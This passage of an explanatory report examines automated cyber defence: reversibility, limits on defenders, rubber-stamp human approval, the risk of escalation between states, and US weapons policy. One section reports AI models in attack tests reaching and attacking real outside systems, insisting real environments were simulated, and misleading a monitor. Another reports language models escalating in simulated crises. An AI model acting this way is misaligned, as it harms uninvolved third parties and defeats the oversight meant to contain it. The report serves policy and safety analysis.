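In May 2026, CISA and five partner agencies from the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. It advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to enterprises*. It also recommends starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. The guidance is about agents built on language models, but its advice makes as much sense for a small trained policy.

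In the NCSC's framework, the risk of automating an action depends on its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one laptop for an hour is low-risk on all five, but resetting every password in a company is high-risk on most of them, so a person should probably decide whether to do it.

An action is easy to undo only if the undo command can still reach the machine. During the N-able incident, the quarantine left one port open for remote management, so Mechdyne could still reach the machines. CrowdStrike's customers often had no such connection. Microsoft's device isolation keeps a link to its security services for this reason, and the isolation ends automatically after a set time.

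Automatically releasing an isolated machine limits the harm if the isolation was a mistake, but it may let an intruder back in if the machine was compromised and nobody has cleaned it by then. *BlueSTAR* describes the same problem with stolen passwords, where lifting a restriction early lets the attacker return, while keeping it in place indefinitely disrupts legitimate work.

### Limits on what the defender can touch

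A company could forbid the defender to touch its most important servers, such as domain controllers, but intruders target those servers. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breached a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks. In more than 35% of cases, the ransomware spread mainly from a domain controller.

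Microsoft therefore offers partial containment for domain controllers and similar servers, which blocks the attacker's activity while the server keeps working. Microsoft says its predictive shielding feature also restricts accounts that the attacker seems likely to use next, including those of domain administrators. This may stop an attack earlier, but it also restricts important accounts based on a prediction.

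Enriquez recommends limits that take the whole system into account. For example, one rule might bar the defender from disabling the last working administrator account, and another from disabling more than three accounts an hour. The first rule would probably have kept Enriquez's test network usable. An intruder could get around the second by getting the defender to disable three unimportant accounts, then using a fourth freely. Reaching the limit should therefore alert a person immediately.

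Testing can catch some mistakes before they spread. Microsoft first runs new detectors in audit mode, then releases them gradually. It maintains a precision of at least 99% for detectors that trigger containment, so no more than one containment in 100 is wrong. That figure comes from Microsoft's own production data and doesn't show how the detectors perform against someone deliberately trying to trigger them, or whether the mistakes happen together.

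Designers can also require extra checks before any disruptive action, as Zhang and colleagues do. They prove that such a check can't increase wrong containments. This is true of any check that can only block actions, even one that blocks them at random, so the important measure is how many real attacks the check leaves uncontained.

### Training for the worst cases

Reinforcement learning usually optimises the average return, even if that allows rare disasters. Suppose one defender loses 8 points in every run, while another loses 3 points in 95% of runs and 80 in the rest. The second defender's average loss is 6.85 points, so ordinary training would favour it.

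Risk-sensitive training gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as by optimising the average of the worst 5% of runs. In this example it would favour the steady defender, with a loss of 8 instead of 80. There is little evidence that it works in network defence. Bates and colleagues measured the worst 5% of cases on CAGE 2, but only to compare defenders that were already trained. The method also can't prepare a defender for disasters missing from its simulator.

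Zhang and colleagues' system is more likely to ask a person when a situation is unfamiliar. Its evidence score depends partly on how many stored training situations resemble the present one, and it falls when there are few. They report that low scores tended to go with weak evidence and disagreement between the policies. But disagreement is itself part of the score, so some of that association is expected, and they don't report how often a low score preceded a wrong decision. An intruder who uses an administrator's password in an ordinary way might not look unfamiliar.

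### When approval becomes a formality

A person on the loop may have very little time to stop an action. At QNET, the software completed the isolation 26 seconds after deciding on it, so even an attentive analyst could realistically only have reversed it afterwards. A kill switch is more useful against a long series of mistakes, such as a defender working its way through a company's accounts, if someone notices in time. In the 2025 incident that Enriquez describes, the analysts saw the effects but mistook them for an attack.

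Requiring approval doesn't help if the person can't judge the request. Steelwise's *What NCSC said this month* quotes the NCSC's warning about agents whose "actions occur faster than humans can review them". If a defender sends one analyst 60 requests an hour, the analyst has a minute for each. That may be enough to confirm that a laptop belongs to an accountant, but not to find out why it connected to a server.

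High accuracy makes careless approval harder to notice. If 99% of a defender's requests are correct, an analyst who approves everything without reading it is also right 99% of the time. The company then still waits for human approval but gets almost no protection from it, and it can blame the analyst when a wrong request is approved.

Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping related requests, sending urgent ones first and limiting how many each analyst receives. They haven't tested this with analysts, but they propose measuring decision times and the number of overruled recommendations. A company could also mix in a few requests it knows are wrong and count how many its analysts approve.

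## Could automated defence escalate a conflict between states?

A company that isolates the wrong laptop harms only itself, but if a government's automated defender disables the wrong machine in another country, that country may retaliate. Escalation means that one side in a dispute increases its effort or violence, by military, diplomatic, economic or other means, to show resolve and win. This is close to the definition in Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence*, which treats a crisis as bargaining backed by threats.

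There is no publicly documented case of an automated defender escalating a conflict between states, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from past cyber operations, surveys, war games and AI agents that entered systems without permission.

### How far the defender reaches

The risk depends mostly on whose machines the defender touches:

| Reach | Example | Who suffers from a mistake |
|---|---|---|
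| Own network | Isolating a server | The defender's own organisation |
| Decoys and tracing | A fake document that reports where a thief opens it | Usually nobody, but the tracing code may run on a foreign government's machine |
| Third-party machines | Deleting malware from a hijacked router | The router's owner, who may know nothing about the attack |
| Counter-attack | Disabling the intruder's own servers | Another state, or whoever else uses those servers |

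A defender can isolate its own server without identifying the intruder, but to counter-attack it has to know who the intruder is, which machines belong to the intruder and what else those machines do. The further a response reaches beyond the defender's own network, the more the defender can get wrong, and the less reason the people it harms have to forgive the mistake.

Defenders can use decoys without acting outside their own networks. According to Axios, participants in the US Army's exercise with technology companies explored how to lure and manipulate an adversary's AI agents. The Army could do that entirely inside its own network.

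### Blaming the wrong state

Suppose an electricity company in country A traces an intrusion to a server in country B and finds a hacking tool that B's intelligence service is known to use. Suppose also that B's government is responsible for 10% of the intrusions that come through such servers, and that its hackers use the tool in 80% of their operations, while other attackers use it in 10% of theirs. Of every 100 intrusions, B's government would use the tool in 8 and other attackers would use it in 9. The probability that B's government is responsible is therefore 8/17, or 47%, even though both the server and the tool suggest that it is.

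For this mistake to escalate a conflict, five things have to happen:

1. The defender blames B wrongly.
2. It has permission to act against machines in B.
3. Its action does noticeable harm.
4. B traces the action to A and believes it was deliberate.
5. B's officials respond with something more harmful.

If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five happening would be about 3%. Permission is the weakest step, because A's government can withhold it. Microsoft's attack disruption acts on its customers' own machines and accounts, and the Army plans Project Griffin for its own network.

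### Hitting a hijacked bystander

A defender can identify the attacker correctly and still hit the wrong machine. Volt Typhoon sent its traffic through hijacked routers in American homes and small offices, so an automatic counter-attack on the source address would have hit those routers. The FBI got a court's permission before deleting the malware from hundreds of them in December 2023.

Suppose that B attacks A through a hospital's server in country C. A's defender disables the server, and the hospital has to cancel operations. If C is friendly to A, its government would be more likely to demand an apology and compensation than to retaliate. But an attacker who knows how the defender responds could choose the bystander deliberately, for example by routing the attack through the military network of a country that A already distrusts.

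### Two systems that respond to each other

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns that when AI reacts to AI, the time for diplomacy could shrink from hours to milliseconds. Suppose state A's system disables one server in state B. State B's system responds by disabling two in state A, and each side then disables twice as many as it has just lost. If each response takes 30 seconds, the tenth comes after five minutes and disables 1,024 servers.

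A fast exchange would die out quickly if each response disabled half as many servers as the last. For the exchange to grow as the scenario describes, both systems must have authority to act abroad and must respond more strongly than the attack they suffered. These are strong assumptions, since one government can break the cycle by limiting its own system to containment. Requiring an official's approval would also break it, if the official had time to find out what had happened.

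### Spying that looks like preparation for sabotage

An intruder can use the same access to copy files or shut down equipment. In the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019), Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano describe the worry that states will mistake intelligence collection for a more dangerous intrusion and respond to it. However, they conclude that cyber operations have mostly calmed crises.

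An automated defender that pursues an intruder into another state's network could be mistaken for an attacker. Suppose state A's defender follows an intruder back to state B's military network and leaves monitoring software there to warn of the next attack. B's staff find the software during a border dispute. They can't tell whether A wants to watch the network or disable it, and B's generals may want to strike while they still can.

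That last decision is the least likely part. Governments often find foreign spies in their networks without going to war over it. Even when Volt Typhoon appeared to be preparing for sabotage, the US government responded with public warnings and the router clean-up instead of military force. A government already expecting an attack might be less patient.

### What people choose in surveys and war games

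The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, writing in Good Authority, describe an experiment with almost 1,100 Americans. Each participant read about an attack on critical infrastructure. The attacker used hacking, airstrikes or nuclear weapons, and the consequences also varied. When the attack killed thousands of people, this is how many supported retaliating with airstrikes:

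| Type of attack | Support for airstrikes |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 42% |
| Conventional | 55% |
| Nuclear | 62% |

People were therefore more restrained after a cyberattack that did the same harm, but 42% is still a lot of support for bombing another country. Kreps and Schneider suggest that participants may have had trouble imagining a cyberattack that kills thousands.

*Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans support retaliation in kind and favour stronger responses as the harm grows. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), a study of 2,025 Americans, found that people were less willing to retaliate when the attribution was less certain, though their willingness also depended on whom they suspected. In one example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), participants compared a 70% chance that China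 was responsible for an attack with a 40% chance that the United Kingdom was.

Jensen and Valeriano surveyed 1,000 people in each of the United States, Russia and Israel about a crisis between two imaginary nuclear powers. They varied whether the crisis involved a cyber incident and whether participants could choose a cyber response. They conclude that people tend not to choose military force when a cyber response is available. They also cite Schneider's analysis of war games from 2011 to 2016, in which officials used offensive cyber capabilities only after conventional strikes, partly because they feared nuclear escalation.

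*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game in which 580 players handled a crisis where hackers could threaten the systems that control nuclear weapons. Overconfidence among players who could hack the other side was a greater problem than fear of being hacked, because it encouraged more aggressive attacks on the other side's weapons. Fear of being hacked didn't push players into using nuclear weapons first, but vulnerable players tended to delegate launch decisions in advance or automate them.

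The people who showed restraint in these studies all had time to consider what to do. An automated defender with standing permission to counter-attack would act before anyone could consider the decision, so these studies are poor evidence that automated counter-attacks would be safe.

### What happened after real operations

Real cyber operations have also led to little escalation. The Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019) examined cyber actions between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them." In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, the United States responded with a limited cyber operation instead of airstrikes, so hacking may have replaced a more violent response.

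Researchers can count only the operations they know about, and governments have become more willing to act since 2016. RUSI's *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world* describes a US shift from restraint towards a more proactive approach. Healey and Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that the effect depends on the political situation, so an operation that eases tension in one crisis may trigger conflict in another. The Atlantic Council's review *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* finds no basis in existing research for confidence that cyber operations are safe once a military crisis has begun.

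Language models have been less restrained in simulated crises. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three newer models through 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. These models were playing national leaders, so the results are weak evidence of how a program that isolates servers would behave. They are more relevant if a government asks a language model how to respond to an attack.

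### Agents that misjudged their boundaries

A government's automated defender might leave the government's network even if it has been forbidden to. The closest evidence comes from attack tests in which AI models entered real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four such incidents involving its Claude models. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Their instructions also didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack.

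Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, but when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on.

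Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying. It kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. Clearer evidence didn't meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stood down only when Anthropic made the evidence unambiguous. A monitor that Anthropic tested later was also misled by the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and would have missed the incident.

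Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, because it had told the models to attack something and removed their usual cybersecurity safeguards. A small policy that can only choose among 145 actions on 13 listed machines couldn't make the same mistake. The incidents are more relevant to language-model defenders that can type any command, especially if their job includes pursuing intruders.

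Clearly stating the permitted targets should help to keep an automated defender from attacking other systems, because Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Newer models still took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, so a firewall that the defender can't change would be a safer boundary than an instruction. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

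But an agent sometimes needs outside access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### Weapons rules that leave out software

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. But the 2023 version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" in paragraph 1.1.b(1). An agent that attacks foreign computers therefore doesn't need the approvals that the directive would require for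 an autonomous missile.

Even for physical weapons, the directive is more lenient about local defence. An operator-supervised system can skip the senior review if it protects a staffed base from fast or overwhelming attacks and targets only objects, not people. A similar distinction would make sense for software, with light rules for containment inside a military network and senior approval for any action that reaches outside it.

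A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the policy to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The 2023 exclusion may therefore not last. US senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rushed update could shorten testing or weaken human judgement over the use of force.

International law still applies to software that the directive leaves out. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it can't escape that responsibility by saying a program chose the target. A state injured by another state's breach of international law may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the other state stop. They must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible where possible. Before taking them, the injured state normally has to demand that the other state stop,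 though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights without first making that demand.

A state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the original wrong, and it acts at its own risk if it misidentifies that state. In the earlier example, A would be relying on a 47% chance that B was responsible. International law has no general ban on espionage, and governments disagree about when an intrusion is unlawful. If B's intrusion was lawful, A would have no right to take countermeasures even if it had identified B correctly. A state may use military force in self-defence only in response to an armed attack, which is a much higher threshold.

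Companies have fewer options. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally makes it a crime to enter or damage someone else's computer without permission, even if that computer is attacking yours. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar effect. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have let American companies go further in pursuing intruders, but neither became law. A company that buys an automated defender should therefore make sure the defender can't act outside the company's own systems.

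### The Army's attacking agents

The US Army is also planning agents for attack. Army Cyber Command, which handles both defence and offence, has a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE for agents that would move through networks on their own, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". The tool must work with "minimal human oversight", according to public documents cited in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026). On October 8, 2026, the Army and its partner organisation chose one company's bid from 65 initial proposals.

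Biddle (2026) obtained documents meant for potential contractors and reported on them in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. Stanciuc reports that, according to one document, offensive missions are the main focus and neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a halt to AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems such a mandate is "incredibly dangerous", since AI systems have already knowingly attacked unintended targets.

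Public slides show a prototype planned for around November 23, about six months after work was due to start. That date looked optimistic, since a contract was still to follow in October. The plans therefore indicate what the Army wants but not what its agents can do.

ECHOTRIBBLE is hard to classify as defence or attack because "neutralizing threats" could describe either. Another state that found such an agent in its network would have trouble telling whether it had chased an intruder there or come to prepare an attack. That state might then suspect the Army's purely defensive agents too, since the same command runs both programmes.

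The Army has been more cautious about its defensive agents. "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," Eubank said, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. DefenseScoop also reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, acknowledged that autonomous agents in cyberspace raise policy and legal questions. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute describe a "control deficit" and argue that the rules for such agents remain underdeveloped.

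### Why containment at home may calm a crisis

Most automated defence acts only inside the defended network. A government that isolates its own server doesn't have to justify this as a countermeasure, because it generally has the right to disconnect its own machines. It also doesn't have to identify the intruder. All four scenarios above require action outside the defended network, so a defender that can't act there avoids them.

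Containment could make conflict less likely. An intruder that expects to lose access within minutes has less to gain from breaking in. A government that has limited the damage also has less reason to retaliate, and its officials have more time to find out who was responsible.

Suppose an intruder has access to 20 power companies and a defender begins removing it from three of them. The intruder may decide to cause blackouts through the other 17 before it loses access to those as well. This is most plausible during a crisis, when the intruder already expects to need the access soon. Companies could reduce the danger by coordinating the removal, or by quietly limiting what the intruder's stolen accounts can do before removing it.

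The other danger is a false alarm. If an automated defender shut down part of an electricity network during a crisis, officials might mistake this for an attack, as the analysts did in Enriquez's 2025 case, and blame a rival state. Checking the defender's log before the government responded would quickly correct the mistake.
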